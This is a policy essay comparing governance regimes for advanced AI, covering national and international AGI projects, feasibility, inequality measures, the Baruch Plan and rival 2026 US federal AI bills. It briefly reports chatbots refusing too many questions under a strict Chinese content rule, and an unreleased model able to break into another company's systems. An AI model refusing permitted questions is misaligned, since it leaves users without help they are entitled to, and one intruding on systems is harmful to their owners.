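| Chance of setting it up | Whether incumbents would accept it; speed of set-up; need for new laws; need for heavy government funding |

"Private or public" counts as description here because the label adds nothing to other rows, which already record who controls the project, who profits and how well it can enforce safety standards. Whether a project precludes others could matter a great deal, but the entry is "no" for all six models, so the row can't affect the ranking. The rows in the last group mostly concern how worthwhile it is to pursue a regime, which the advocate should judge separately from how good the regime would be.

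The number of matching rows is a misleading measure of how similar two regimes are. The Manhattan and CERN models agree on 13 of the 17 rows but disagree on three of the four that are closest to ends rather than means. According to the table, a CERN for AGI would reduce international conflict and give all governments a share and control, whereas a Manhattan Project would increase conflict and give a share and control to only one government.

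They do agree on concentration of power, which the table rates "high" for both and "low" for open global investment with a single company. The low rating is odd, because in Bostrom's sketch the government might help the company by obstructing its competitors. Bostrom's reason for expecting less concentration anyway is that the company and the government could each refuse to go along with the other. But a project jointly controlled by many governments would also have many parties able to refuse. An advocate who cares about domination would do better to replace the row with a narrower question, such as whether any one person or government could use the AI without anyone else's agreement.

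A regime can also do well on one means and badly on another. The three government-run models get "medium-high" for enforcing safety standards, open global investment gets "medium" and the status quo "low". On protecting secrets, though, the Manhattan model does best and the two international projects do worst. Bostrom worries that spying would be hard to prevent in an international project because its staff would come from all over the world, some perhaps with diplomatic protection. A thief who copied a model could run it without any of the project's safety rules. The table doesn't show whether better enforcement outweighs the greater risk of theft, and somebody has to estimate that before using either row.

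### How value commitments change the list

Someone who puts avoiding catastrophe first values public ownership only as a means to that end. It may lower the risk, because a government doesn't need to show investors a profit and can enforce rules on its own project. It may also raise the risk, if a national project alarms other countries into racing. If those effects cancelled out, this person wouldn't care who owned the AI. They would probably rank the verified halt high on worth, whatever its chances.

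A democrat may think it wrong to put a technology as important as AI under private rather than public ownership, even if the owners would manage it well, because people ought to govern themselves. Estlund argues that knowing best doesn't give anyone the right to rule, and calls the opposite assumption the "expert/boss fallacy". On this view, a regime can produce good results and still be unacceptable.

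The democrat still has to define the goal carefully. The American public owned the Manhattan Project, yet even the vice-president didn't know about it. If self-government is what matters, the relevant feature is control that answers to voters, and public ownership is at best a means to it. The democrat also has to specify which voters. A US-only project could satisfy someone who thinks Americans should decide what happens in America, but not someone who thinks everyone affected by AI should have a say.

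Other people care most about domination. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination, meaning that nobody has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in other people's lives, whether or not they use it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies this definition to AI and concludes that even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent governor would dominate citizens who had no effective way to contest its decisions. By the same reasoning, concentrated control counts against a national project, even a safe one with kind leaders. Someone who cares most about avoiding catastrophe would object to concentrated control only if it made catastrophe more likely.

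This commitment doesn't favour private companies by default. In a companion paper on existing arrangements, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) judges that the leading AI developers already have an uncontrolled capacity of this kind, because the people their products affect can't contest a release and the companies can rewrite their own safety commitments. The draft treaty for a halt would create a similar problem by letting two powers authorise strikes on countries that never signed it.

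People with these different commitments may want some of the same features for different reasons. Bostrom suggests that foreign governments could hold digital keys to an American company's data centres, which would keep running only while enough of those governments sent regular signed messages. A large group of them could shut down the project, but no single country could. Someone worried about domination would value this almost as an end in itself, because it removes the American government's capacity to act alone. For someone worried about catastrophe, it is a means that could backfire, because the keys that could stop a reckless training run could also switch off a careful project at a bad moment.

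### Four published sets of criteria

MacAskill's list for Forethought gives the desirable features of an international AGI project in "approximately descending order of importance". The project should be politically feasible, have at least a short monopoly on AGI, prevent any single country from ending up in control of superintelligence, benefit countries outside the project, and, where possible, avoid making major decisions permanent.

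MacAskill can't mean that feasibility takes strict priority over the other items, because the status quo is always the most feasible option and would automatically win. He later writes that most of the gains come from the monopoly and from preventing the leading country from sliding into dictatorship, and he recommends looking for the most feasible option that achieves both. In effect, he sets two thresholds and uses feasibility to choose among the options that meet them.

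Most of MacAskill's list consists of means rather than ends. The monopoly would give the developer time to slow down, let it ban dangerous uses and make the model easier to guard. Outsiders should benefit so that they have less reason to steal the model or race. MacAskill adds that sharing benefits is also fairer and would improve people's lives, which are the only reasons on the list that clearly describe ends. Anyone who adopted the list would therefore adopt his beliefs about what the means would achieve as well as his values, and those beliefs are open to dispute. MacAskill notes that a project more centralised than private enterprise could lead to concentration and abuse of power, so the monopoly he ranks second could endanger the aim he ranks third.

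Rost's framework has six dimensions, each of which is a necessary condition:

- *Legitimacy*: the people whom decisions bind can understand and reasonably accept the reasons for them.
- *Accountability*: someone can see what the institution does, make it explain itself and impose consequences.
- *Corrigibility*: people can correct the system or shut it down.
- *Non-domination*: nobody has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere in others' lives.
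- *Subsidiarity*: authority sits at the lowest level that can use it effectively.
- *Institutional resilience*: the arrangement doesn't collapse when part of it fails.

Under Rost's six criteria, a proposal that fails any one is inadequate. The list mixes ends with means. Corrigibility and resilience look like means to safety, while non-domination and perhaps legitimacy are ends for many people. Rost treats subsidiarity as both, since local control can be more effective and can also be valuable as self-government. Rost leaves out fair distribution, among other candidates, and none of the six directly measures the likelihood of catastrophe, so someone whose first priority is avoiding catastrophe would need to add that criterion.

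Rost applies the framework to six existing arrangements, rating each as strong, adequate, strained or failing on each dimension. The arrangements are the use of risk-scoring software in American criminal sentencing, the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) rules for medical AI, the EU AI Act, the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections (as a possible model for AI), the UK's AI Security Institute, and the leading AI companies' voluntary commitments. Rost emphasises that the ratings are one person's judgements.

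Whether an arrangement passes depends heavily on the minimum rating required. If every dimension must be at least adequate, all six arrangements fail, including the FDA, which does well on most dimensions but has strained resilience. If an arrangement only has to avoid a "failing" rating, four pass, and only the British institute and the companies' voluntary commitments drop out. Neither minimum ranks the four that pass, and neither does Hammerton and Patra's rule, which requires one option to match or beat the other on every dimension. The sentencing software and the EU AI Act have identical ratings on all six dimensions, and in every other pair among the four, each arrangement beats the other on at least one dimension.

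A useful arrangement can also fail the conditions. The British institute fails on corrigibility because it can't make a company change or withhold a model, while the companies' voluntary commitments are only "strained" there because companies can correct themselves. Yet the institute's reports have led OpenAI to repair its safeguards. Labelling an arrangement inadequate therefore doesn't settle whether the world is better off with it.

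The same difficulty arises with the three conditions in Risse's *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*. To serve human rights, a jurisdiction needs the power to enforce its rules on AI developers, a large AI industry under its authority, and a real commitment to rights. China, the United States and the European Union each meet at most two. China meets two, so neither of the others could rank above it on a count of conditions. But Risse also argues that effective enforcement without a commitment to rights strengthens repression. The value of enforcement therefore depends on that commitment, and an advocate who counted enforcement as a separate good would misjudge China's record.

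Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn propose a method that relies on neither conditions nor ideals. They call it a "vector field", after the mathematical device that attaches an arrow to every point in a space. Each point is a set of political values, and the arrow shows how someone with those values should adjust their priorities if superintelligence is coming. If a person gives economic equality an emphasis of X today, the aim is to find a function f such that they should give it f(X) in the new circumstances. This is useful only if f has some pattern across ideologies, because otherwise f would just be a list of separate answers for each ideology.

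One argument for sharing the benefits of superintelligence widely is that it could make societies so rich that generosity would cost very little. If the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of output would be enough to pay everyone alive in 2018 $40,000 a year. Even someone who cares only slightly about poverty today would then have reason to support such a payment. Whether a rich country gave away 0.1% or 10% would matter less than whether it gave anything at all. Another argument is that sharing is fair, because a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI bears some of the risk and should get some of the benefit.

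The coalition project reserves 5% of its equity for countries in good standing, divided equally, and another 5% divided in proportion to population, which would give most of the world a guaranteed stake. Open global investment relies more on taxes, foreign aid and the hope that at least one very rich shareholder will be generous. Bostrom and colleagues' argument implies that people with quite different politics should all count the guarantee in the coalition's favour, and give it more weight than they would for an ordinary company.

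But the arrows don't produce a ranking by themselves. Two people can move in the same direction from different starting points and still disagree about which regime is better. The arrows also conflict. The paper calls for governance that can impose decisions on the whole world quickly and for avoiding unnecessary concentration of power, but it doesn't assign weights to these aims. Each arrow also applies only when other things are equal, and real regimes differ in many ways at once. People with different values can agree on this set of criteria more easily than on the other three, but it helps them least in choosing a regime.

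### Is share ownership more equal than a national project?

Bostrom's fairness calculation is the most precise attempt to compare regimes by something close to an end. Line up the world's people from the smallest stake to the largest, and plot the share of the total that the poorest 10%, 20% and so on hold between them. This is the Lorenz curve. If B is the area under it, the Gini coefficient is

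G = 1 − 2B.

In a US-only project where all Americans have equal stakes and nobody else has any, the curve stays at zero for the first 95.8% of people and then rises in a straight line to 1. The area under it is a triangle with a base of 0.042 and a height of 1, so B = 0.021 and G = 0.958, which Bostrom rounds to 0.96. In general, when a fraction h of people share something equally and the rest have none, G = 1 − h.

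The estimate of 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership has much weaker support. Bostrom starts from a published Gini coefficient of 0.889 for global wealth and raises it a little because shares are more concentrated than other wealth. In the United States, the richest 1% own about 35% of all wealth but 54% of publicly traded shares.

We can check how much the estimate demands. If a fraction h of the world's people own any shares, and the Gini coefficient among those owners is g, then the coefficient for everyone is

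G = 1 − h(1 − g).

Suppose g is 0.8, somewhat lower than for the world's wealth as a whole. Bostrom's range then requires 40% to 50% of people to own shares, including through pension funds. That seems high for a world in which many people have no savings to invest. If fewer than about 21% of people owned shares, ownership would be more unequal than under the US-only project. If owners were more equal, with a g of 0.7, that threshold would be 14%. The comparison therefore depends on how many people own shares, and Bostrom gives no figure for that.

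Even a correct figure would measure stakes in profits better than influence, because a few people can control a company that many people own. Bostrom suggests that founders or other key parties might receive shares with 1,000 votes each. If they held 1% of all shares this way and everyone else's shares had one vote each, they would have 1,000 votes for every 99 held by others, or 91% of the total. If the remaining votes were spread as unequally as Bostrom thinks shares are, the Gini coefficient for votes would be about 0.99. Bostrom offers the vote numbers only as an illustration and says that votes should ideally be widely held as well.

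Ordinary shares have a milder version of the problem. The fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street control about a quarter of the votes in S&P 500 companies. Bostrom compares them with elected politicians, to whom citizens also delegate decisions. The comparison is strained because people seldom choose a pension fund for how it votes, and a rich saver delegates far more votes than a poor one.

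Votes can also overstate influence. A shareholder with 5% of the votes can't decide anything if somebody else has a majority. In the coalition project, the United States would hold 52% of the equity, enough to decide every ordinary question alone. Under open global investment, the American government could still block a product or halt development. The calculation leaves out this power, which belongs to the same 4.2% of people as in the national project.

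In Bostrom's favour, the figure for the national project is also too generous. It assumes that every American has equal influence, which was far from true of the Manhattan Project. If only one American in ten had any real influence, the coefficient would be 0.996. Bostrom also points out that several governments would tax an AGI company's profits and spend the money on their citizens, and that competition between companies would pass some of the gains on to customers. A government project could also share its gains, but it wouldn't have to.

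The calculation shows that a public project need not include more people than a private one. It also gives some support to open global investment as a way to share profits, especially across countries. Both regimes could score close to 1 on influence, so the advocate would learn more by asking who could stop a dangerous decision.

### The dilemma for resemblance

The Gini calculation began with share ownership, which can be observed, and became less certain as it got closer to what people care about. Every attempt to rank regimes by resemblance faces the same choice between observable features and features that matter more to people but are less certain.

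The advocate can compare regimes with the ideal on observable features, such as whether governments hold the votes or whether inspectors may enter data centres. This comparison gives new information because anyone can check these features by reading a treaty. But it is an unreliable guide to a regime's value, because a feature's effects depend on the rest of the regime, and even the way the feature is worded can change the result.

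Suppose instead that the advocate compares regimes on the ends themselves, such as the risk of catastrophe or how free people are from domination. As Schwarz points out, resemblance is then a good guide if the values of the basic goods, X₁ to Xₙ, simply add up:

V = V₁(X₁) + … + Vₙ(Xₙ).

Each Vᵢ must also be *monotonic*, meaning that more of the good is always better.

In Schwarz's example of a value that isn't monotonic, the ideal amount of some good is 7, but only amounts below 6 are attainable. If value doesn't rise steadily towards 7, the best attainable amount could be 2, and getting as near to 6 as possible would be a mistake. Means often work this way. A government might think that one well-supervised AGI project is best, that two evenly matched projects would race dangerously, and that ten would be safer than two because none could dominate. If one project isn't attainable, getting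 as close to one as possible would mean having two, which would race. It is harder to think of an end that works this way. For example, less freedom from domination is hardly ever better than more.

The condition needs a further clause, however. If the ideal has as much as possible of every good, any difference from it is a shortfall. But ends can conflict, and the best combination may be a compromise. Suppose the ideal scores 8 for safety and 8 for personal freedom, and 16 is the highest total anyone could achieve. The ideal then becomes unattainable, leaving option A, with 10 for safety and 5 for freedom, and option B, with 7 and 5. A is clearly better, since it is safer and just as free. But B is closer to the ideal. B differs from it by a total of 4 (1 on safety and 3 on freedom), while A differs by 5 (2 and 3), because A's extra safety counts as distance from the ideal.

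The remedy is to subtract any surplus from the shortfalls. If V* is the value of the ideal, an option's net shortfall is

D = V* − V.

With this measure, A falls short by 1 and B by 4, which is the right order. But the formula also shows why the measure is of so little help. V* is the same for every option, so ranking regimes by the smallest D is the same as ranking them by the largest V. When we compare two regimes, V* cancels out:

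D(A) − D(B) = V(B) − V(A).

The advocate could replace the ideal with any other fixed number and get the same ranking. To calculate D, the advocate must first estimate how much of each end every regime would provide and decide how to weigh the ends, and those estimates and weights are enough to compare the regimes directly.

Comparisons of regimes tend to become less informative as they become more reliable, and the most reliable ones nearly restate the value ranking. Some observable features ease this tradeoff because they are much closer to the ends than others. Whether one government could train a more powerful model without anyone's permission is almost as easy to check as whether the project is public, and it is much more closely tied to domination. The number of hours it would take to halt a training run has a similarly close tie to safety. An advocate who compares regimes on features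 like these can get a ranking that is both useful and fairly dependable.

An intermediate feature is dependable if there is evidence that it leads to the intended end in the conditions the regime would face. Its presence in the ideal regime doesn't supply that evidence. For example, the power to halt a training run protects people only if most dangerous runs take place where that power applies. Someone who has chosen good intermediate features has already done much of the work of comparing regimes directly, and doesn't need to ask which regime looks most like the ideal.

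### What an ideal is still good for

An ideal can help people discover their ends. The advocate can imagine the world body in some detail, remove one feature at a time while holding the results constant, and notice which losses still seem regrettable. Inspectors are a means if having fewer of them wouldn't matter so long as everyone stayed equally safe. But if small countries would lose something by having no vote, even though they fared just as well, their vote is probably an end. This is harder to judge with imperfect regimes, because so many other things are wrong with them.

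An ideal also shows how much there is to gain from making more regimes feasible. Suppose the best attainable regime is worth 60 on the advocate's scale and the runner-up 55. They rank the same whether the ideal is worth 65 or 200. But if the ideal is worth 65, the advocate may as well put the whole year's budget into the best attainable regime. If it is worth 200, it could make sense to put part of the budget into changing what governments and companies are willing to accept, even if success is unlikely.

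## Which regimes are within reach, now and later

People call a regime infeasible both when governments and companies are unwilling to accept it and when it is impossible to carry out. Spending money to change what they will accept can help only in the first case. For example, the United States could join a world body for AI next year if its president and two-thirds of its senators wanted to. But no country could carry out a treaty that required inspectors to find every AI chip on Earth by satellite, because no satellite can do that.

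### Inability and unwillingness

In *Political Feasibility*, the philosophers Gilabert and Lawford-Smith start from the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if we could bring it about. On their account, an outcome is infeasible if it conflicts with a *hard constraint*, such as a law of physics. The remaining outcomes are feasible to different degrees. One outcome is more feasible than another if the people who tried to bring it about would be more likely to succeed, given *soft constraints* such as poverty, hostile institutions or national pride. These constraints make success less likely without ruling it out, and people can sometimes loosen them.

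None of the five regimes seems to break a hard constraint. The verified halt comes closest to breaking one, since its inspectors would have to find hidden clusters with just over 16 leading chips. If nobody could do that, countries could still stop building AI, but they couldn't check that others had stopped.

Some critics reject the distinction between hard and soft constraints, and it does become less clear once time matters. A shortage of trained inspectors is a soft constraint over ten years but close to a hard one over six months. A claim that a regime is feasible should therefore include a date.

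The probability in this account also assumes that people try. If the American and Chinese governments sincerely tried to set up a halt, they might well manage it, so the halt would count as fairly feasible. Wiens's *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* objects that such an account misses whatever stops people from trying. For a campaigner, those obstacles are most of the problem. The chance that a regime comes about is the chance that those with the power to create it try, multiplied by the chance that they succeed if they do. Persuasion raises the first number and better inspection technology mostly raises the second, so a campaigner needs to know which one is low.

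Unwillingness also differs from inability because it doesn't excuse a government's failure to act. An advocate deciding what to campaign for has to treat a government's reluctance as a fact to predict, but an American official deciding what the United States ought to do can't, because the official's own government could stop being reluctant. Bostrom's remark that current power-holders have little incentive to accept a UN project is useful to campaigners, but the power-holders can't use it as an excuse for refusing.

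Unwillingness can change quickly, too. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how the White House dismissed national security risks from AI for months, then changed course after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability, in April 2026. Within about two months, the White House had called for a voluntary testing programme, and senior officials were considering mandatory licences. A campaigner who had ruled out licensing in March because the administration opposed it would soon have had reason to reconsider.

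### The nirvana fallacies

In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticised colleagues who compared existing institutions with an ideal and concluded from the gap that the institutions were inefficient. Demsetz called this the "nirvana approach" and recommended comparing real alternatives instead, in a passage that opens the Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023). The target was another economist, Kenneth Arrow, who had argued that free markets invest too little in research because research is risky, and that government or some other non-profit body should therefore pay for it. Demsetz found three fallacies in Arrow's reasoning:

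- **The grass is always greener.** Arrow showed that markets fall short of the ideal, but not that a government would come closer.
- **The free lunch.** Arrow proposed a new kind of contract to spread risk, without counting what it would cost to run a market in such contracts. If the cost is greater than the benefit, the market's absence isn't a failure.
- **People could be different.** Insured people take less care, and Arrow treated this as a special defect of insurance. Demsetz considered it a cost like any other, since real people behave that way.

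Zhang finds all three in AI policy. Some of Zhang's examples are better than others, and it helps to test them as Demsetz would, by comparing real alternatives.

To show that human correction of AI can backfire, Zhang cites Google's Gemini chatbot, which drew a female pope and black Vikings after its makers trained it to be more inclusive. That attempt clearly went wrong, but the relevant comparison is with an uncorrected chatbot. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI made such a comparison in 2022 and found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained on human feedback to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger and had no such training.

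Zhang's example of a free lunch is a 2023 Chinese rule that lists many things generative AI must not produce. Zhang argues that its drafters didn't realise such a strict standard would make chatbots refuse too many questions. These refusals do hurt users, but there is little reason to think the drafters overlooked them. A government that censors the press may be content with a chatbot that declines to talk about politics. The fallacy is to ignore a drawback, and accepting one that others find too great is a different mistake, if it is a mistake at all. The rule also hasn't kept Chinese companies from producing the leading open-weight models.

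The third fallacy fits some of Zhang's cases better than others. Several scholars want the law to require developers to make their language models truthful, and Zhang replies that people speak carelessly too. Yet we expect more accuracy from a medical textbook than from a conversation, without assuming that its authors are infallible. Whether such a duty is realistic depends on how far developers can reduce errors and at what cost. Zhang has a stronger case against very demanding rules on explaining AI decisions. People often can't give the true reasons for their own decisions, so a rule that excludes an opaque AI may leave the decision to a person who is just as opaque. A stricter standard for machines could still be justified, because one flawed model can repeat the same error in millions of cases.

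Zhang doesn't claim to refute any particular proposal, only the reasoning behind it. But Zhang's own reasoning has a similar weakness. Zhang writes that companies under enough market pressure will make their systems safer "automatically, voluntarily, and continuously". This compares real regulators, who face delays and a shortage of experts, to an idealized market in which customers notice danger and punish it. Zhang also says that self-regulation works especially well when users can see the improvement. Customers can see whether a chatbot is rude, but not whether an unreleased model can break into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did in July. Most victims of a catastrophe also wouldn't be customers.

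Cole (2013) argues in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis* that Demsetz examined only one institution in his own well-known article on property rights, though he purported to compare several. Demsetz published that article two years before he criticized the nirvana approach, and Cole calls it a perfect example of that approach.

The advocate should therefore make equally realistic assumptions about both original options. Strict regulation of private companies needs a regulator with enough staff and independence to be strict. A national project needs a president who will put up with oversight of a secret programme. Whoever grants one assumption and doubts the other has more or less chosen the winner in advance. A critic who calls the halt "nirvana" still has to estimate how likely governments are to adopt it.

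### Combining worth with the chance of success

Let p be the chance that a campaign for a regime succeeds, V the worth of that regime, and F the worth of whatever follows if the campaign fails. The worth of pursuing the regime is

pV + (1 − p)F.

People tend to forget F. If failure just leaves the status quo, whose worth we can call S, the formula becomes S + p(V − S). Any regime better than the status quo is then worth some effort, however unlikely it is, and the advocate should back the one with the largest product of gain and chance. If failure would make things worse than they are now, pursuing the regime is better than doing nothing only if

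p > (S − F)/(V − F).

If a failed campaign would do as much harm as a successful one would do good, the chance of success has to be above one half for the campaign to be worth attempting. Forethought warns that a failed push for a world body could leave the United States to proceed alone. This warning concerns only p and F and does not count against V.

F can also be higher than S, because a failed campaign may teach legislators something or leave time to try for another regime. If there is time, F includes the value of pursuing the next option. If there is time for several attempts, and one failure doesn't spoil the next, the advocate can start with the best regime and work down the list. If governments are likely to pay attention for only one year, it may be wiser to begin with a more modest regime.

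Many lists of criteria count feasibility among a regime's merits. Forethought's list puts it first, and the published table of AGI models has rows for whether incumbents would accept a model and how quickly people could set it up. Someone who adds a score for feasibility to V and then multiplies by p has counted the same fact twice. If the score is wp, where w is the weight given to feasibility, the result is

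p(V + wp) + (1 − p)F = pV + (1 − p)F + wp².

The extra term, wp², always favours the easier regime. For example, if failure is worth 0, a regime worth 10 with a 30% chance of success has an expected value of 3, and one worth 5 with a 50% chance has an expected value of 2.5. Including a feasibility score of up to 10 points raises these figures to 3.9 and 5, which wrongly reverses the ranking.

V should include how long a regime would last, because a treaty that collapses after two years protects people for only two years. A treaty's durability is different from the chance that anybody signs it, though people use "feasible" for both.

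### Keeping better options open

Adopting one regime can make others easier or harder to reach. Robert Goodin imagines a choice between the third-best and fourth-best options, the only ones available today. The second-best may become available later, and would be easier to reach from the fourth-best than from the third-best. Goodin thinks this can be a reason to choose the fourth-best now, and recommends policies that are robust to changes in what is feasible.

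Some invented numbers show when this works. Suppose the second-, third- and fourth-best options are worth 80, 60 and 55 in each of two equal periods, and that only the fourth-best can turn into the second-best. Keeping the third-best throughout gives a total of 120. Starting with the fourth-best gives 55 now and 55 + 25q later, where q is the chance of converting it. The fourth-best is the better starting point if q is above 40%. If the second period is four times as long as the first, q only has to be above 25%.

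Oba thinks Goodin's strategy is itself a way of approximating the ideal, only over a longer time. Oba also claims that regimes closer to the ideal usually make the ideal easier to reach, because institutions make similar institutions easier to build. In Oba's example, someone ranks a universal basic income first, a German-style welfare state second and a negative income tax, which pays people with low earnings, third. The negative income tax is structured more like a basic income than the welfare state is, so it may be easier to convert into one, despite its lower rank.

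This is more plausible than the claim that closer regimes are better, but it has exceptions. Oba concedes that a blend of red and white wine can't easily be turned into pure red, while red grapes can, even though they look much less like it. The forces that favour similar institutions also protect existing ones and the people who profit from them. The coalition project looks more like a world body than a private company does, but the United States would start with 52% of the equity and would have to vote away its own majority for the project to become a world body. Open global investment would create shareholders in many countries who could lose money under public control. To judge which of these regimes could later become something better, the advocate has to ask who could block the change and what they would lose by it.

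Some features of a regime keep options open whatever the long-term goal turns out to be. An expiry date, such as the one Forethought wants for its coalition, forces members to decide again, while a rule that members can amend only unanimously makes change harder. But flexibility also makes commitments less reliable. If either power could leave the halt at a month's notice, the other would have a reason to prepare for a race. Foreign investors in an AI company want a promise that binds later governments, because a later government might prefer to break it.

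### Accepting a loss now for the ideal later

In Goodin's case, we give up a little for a better chance at the second-best. It is harder to decide how much to give up for the ideal itself. John Simmons holds that we should judge a reform by its place on the whole route to a perfectly just society. On his view, a step that makes things worse for now can be the right one, as long as it is morally permissible and likely to work.

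Gerald Gaus, another political philosopher, replies that we know too little about the distant peaks for this. We can judge reforms close to our present arrangements because we have experience of similar ones. It is much harder to predict how institutions unlike any we have tried would work, or which steps would lead to them. Gaus cites research in which even the most talented forecasters did little better than chance when predicting much more than five to ten years ahead. Our idea of the ideal is also likely to change on the way, and we might then find that we had made the sacrifice to move in the wrong direction. So Gaus advises against giving up a fairly certain gain for a distant one that we understand poorly.

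The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Suppose a step costs L for certain and has a chance r of leading to an ideal that would bring an extra gain of G. It is worth taking if

rG > L.

Simmons and Gaus could both accept this. Simmons emphasises that G may be enormous, while Gaus emphasises that r is small and that we hardly know how small it is.

If AGI arrives within a few years, the regime in place at that time may shape everything afterwards, so the route to the ideal has to cover years instead of generations. This shorter period helps Simmons's case, since some people can forecast five years ahead with some success. But AI and its politics now change so fast that five years may be as hard to foresee as twenty were before. For example, the best design for a world body depends on how well AI systems will be able to monitor compliance, and nobody can say much about that yet.

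Gaus seems to have the better argument about distant ideals, but a nearby improvement may not be a gain in the long run if it permanently closes off better regimes. An advocate can take that into account without knowing what the ideal looks like, just by noticing that the improvement would be very hard to undo.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States once proposed a world body for nuclear energy similar to the advocate's. In June 1946 its delegate to a UN commission, Bernard Baruch, called for an international authority that would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, starting with the uranium mines. The authority would have wide powers of inspection, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

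The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with countries first banning the bomb and destroying existing stocks within three months, then agreeing on controls. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto. In December the commission backed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan then failed in the Security Council. Soviet scientists tested their first bomb in August 1949.

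No hard constraint prevented agreement, but neither government trusted the other enough to accept the order of steps it proposed. The American order required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its bomb project while America still had bombs, and the Soviet order required the Americans to disarm before they could check anything. Historians disagree about whether gentler terms would have helped. The chance of agreement was probably low on any terms, because Stalin had already ordered a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb.

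Narrower arrangements came later. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear material but doesn't own it. The test-ban treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which countries could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests because the two sides couldn't agree on how many on-site inspections to allow. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, while the other members agreed not to acquire any and accepted inspections.

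These arrangements almost certainly did some good. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine have them. Treaties weren't the only reason, since American security guarantees and the expense of a weapons programme also deterred countries. But Gaus's advice to take the gains within reach looks sound here.

The same arrangements did little to bring about better ones. Nobody has come close to international ownership of nuclear energy since 1946, and the world's arsenals grew to about 70,000 warheads by the mid-1980s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is also hard to improve, because an amendment needs the consent of all five recognised nuclear powers, which have the most to lose from a stricter treaty.

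The failure of Baruch's plan may have done little harm, since an arms race was likely anyway. In terms of the formula, F was close to S. But the inspection agency came 11 years after Baruch's speech, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty 24 years after it. The world had that time because building a bomb took a government years of work and scarce materials. Someone who expects AGI soon can't count on a second or third attempt, and should treat F as the regime people may be left with.

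### The federal AI bills of 2026

American campaigners faced a similar choice in 2026 between taking a law they could get and holding out for a better one. The main bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes its provisions. On 16 October, Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) describe the draft's contents.

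| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Need a licence from the Commerce Department | Register with the department and certify themselves |
| Who can halt a model | The Commerce Secretary, with a hearing and court review available afterwards | A federal court, if the department proves its case |
| Imminent harm required | At least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
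| State laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports | States may impose no new substantive duties | Lose force |
| States' own power to halt a model over catastrophic risk | Remains | Ends |
| Federal standards for evaluators | The department must write them | The department may not write them |

The bills set almost the same threshold of harm, so their main difference over dangerous models is whether the government needs a judge's approval before stopping one. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and for 90 days on a final one, and the company would argue its case afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to persuade a judge before it could stop a model.

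Safety advocates thought this was backwards. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the judge would have to consider the harm a halt would do to the developer and its users, but would not be required to consider the harm of letting the model run. He argued that the draft, which would also remove state powers, would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. Hashim reports that critics also expected evaluators who needed no licence and were paid by the companies to compete to offer the least troublesome audits.

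Anthropic had reason to fear an unchecked power to halt models. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that in June the government forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Bullock, a specialist in AI law, thinks Anthropic's draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act but still called it "pretty reasonable". In comments collected in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Bullock allowed that even someone who takes safety seriously might want weaker emergency powers if they didn't trust the executive branch to use them responsibly. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic had put protection from the government ahead of safety. Both readings fit the draft, because a company's worry about abuse can be sound and also serve its business.

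Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that courts should apply a meaningful standard before halting a model, but not one so high that nobody could ever use the power. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* gives the fullest account of this reply. Cimino conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it so that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and making sure a lab can shut down a model. In June the company had written that states should keep full authority to legislate unless Congress passed a strong law, and its critics thought this draft wasn't strong enough.

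Others objected that the draft went too far. David Sacks, who formerly oversaw AI policy at the White House, said its lower threshold for frontier systems could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026). Technology trade groups want a single national standard. One of them, the CCIA, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how quickly people would adopt AI.

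Anthropic's draft would add compulsory testing, outside evaluation and a new federal procedure for halting a model, so on a checklist of federal features it is closer to ideal oversight than the status quo. But that checklist would miss the loss of state laws and of the chance for stronger ones. Because the Commerce Department couldn't write standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, only another act of Congress could make the rules stricter.

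In July, Bullock had raised the problem of lock-in about the draft that the FRONTIER Act grew out of. The draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Bullock considered its federal framework the best yet proposed, but still judged that passing it as written would do more harm than good. States had passed AI laws much more easily than Congress, so blocking state laws might leave an inadequate federal framework in place indefinitely. The three-year limit didn't remove this worry, because Bullock expected states to pass stronger laws during those years.

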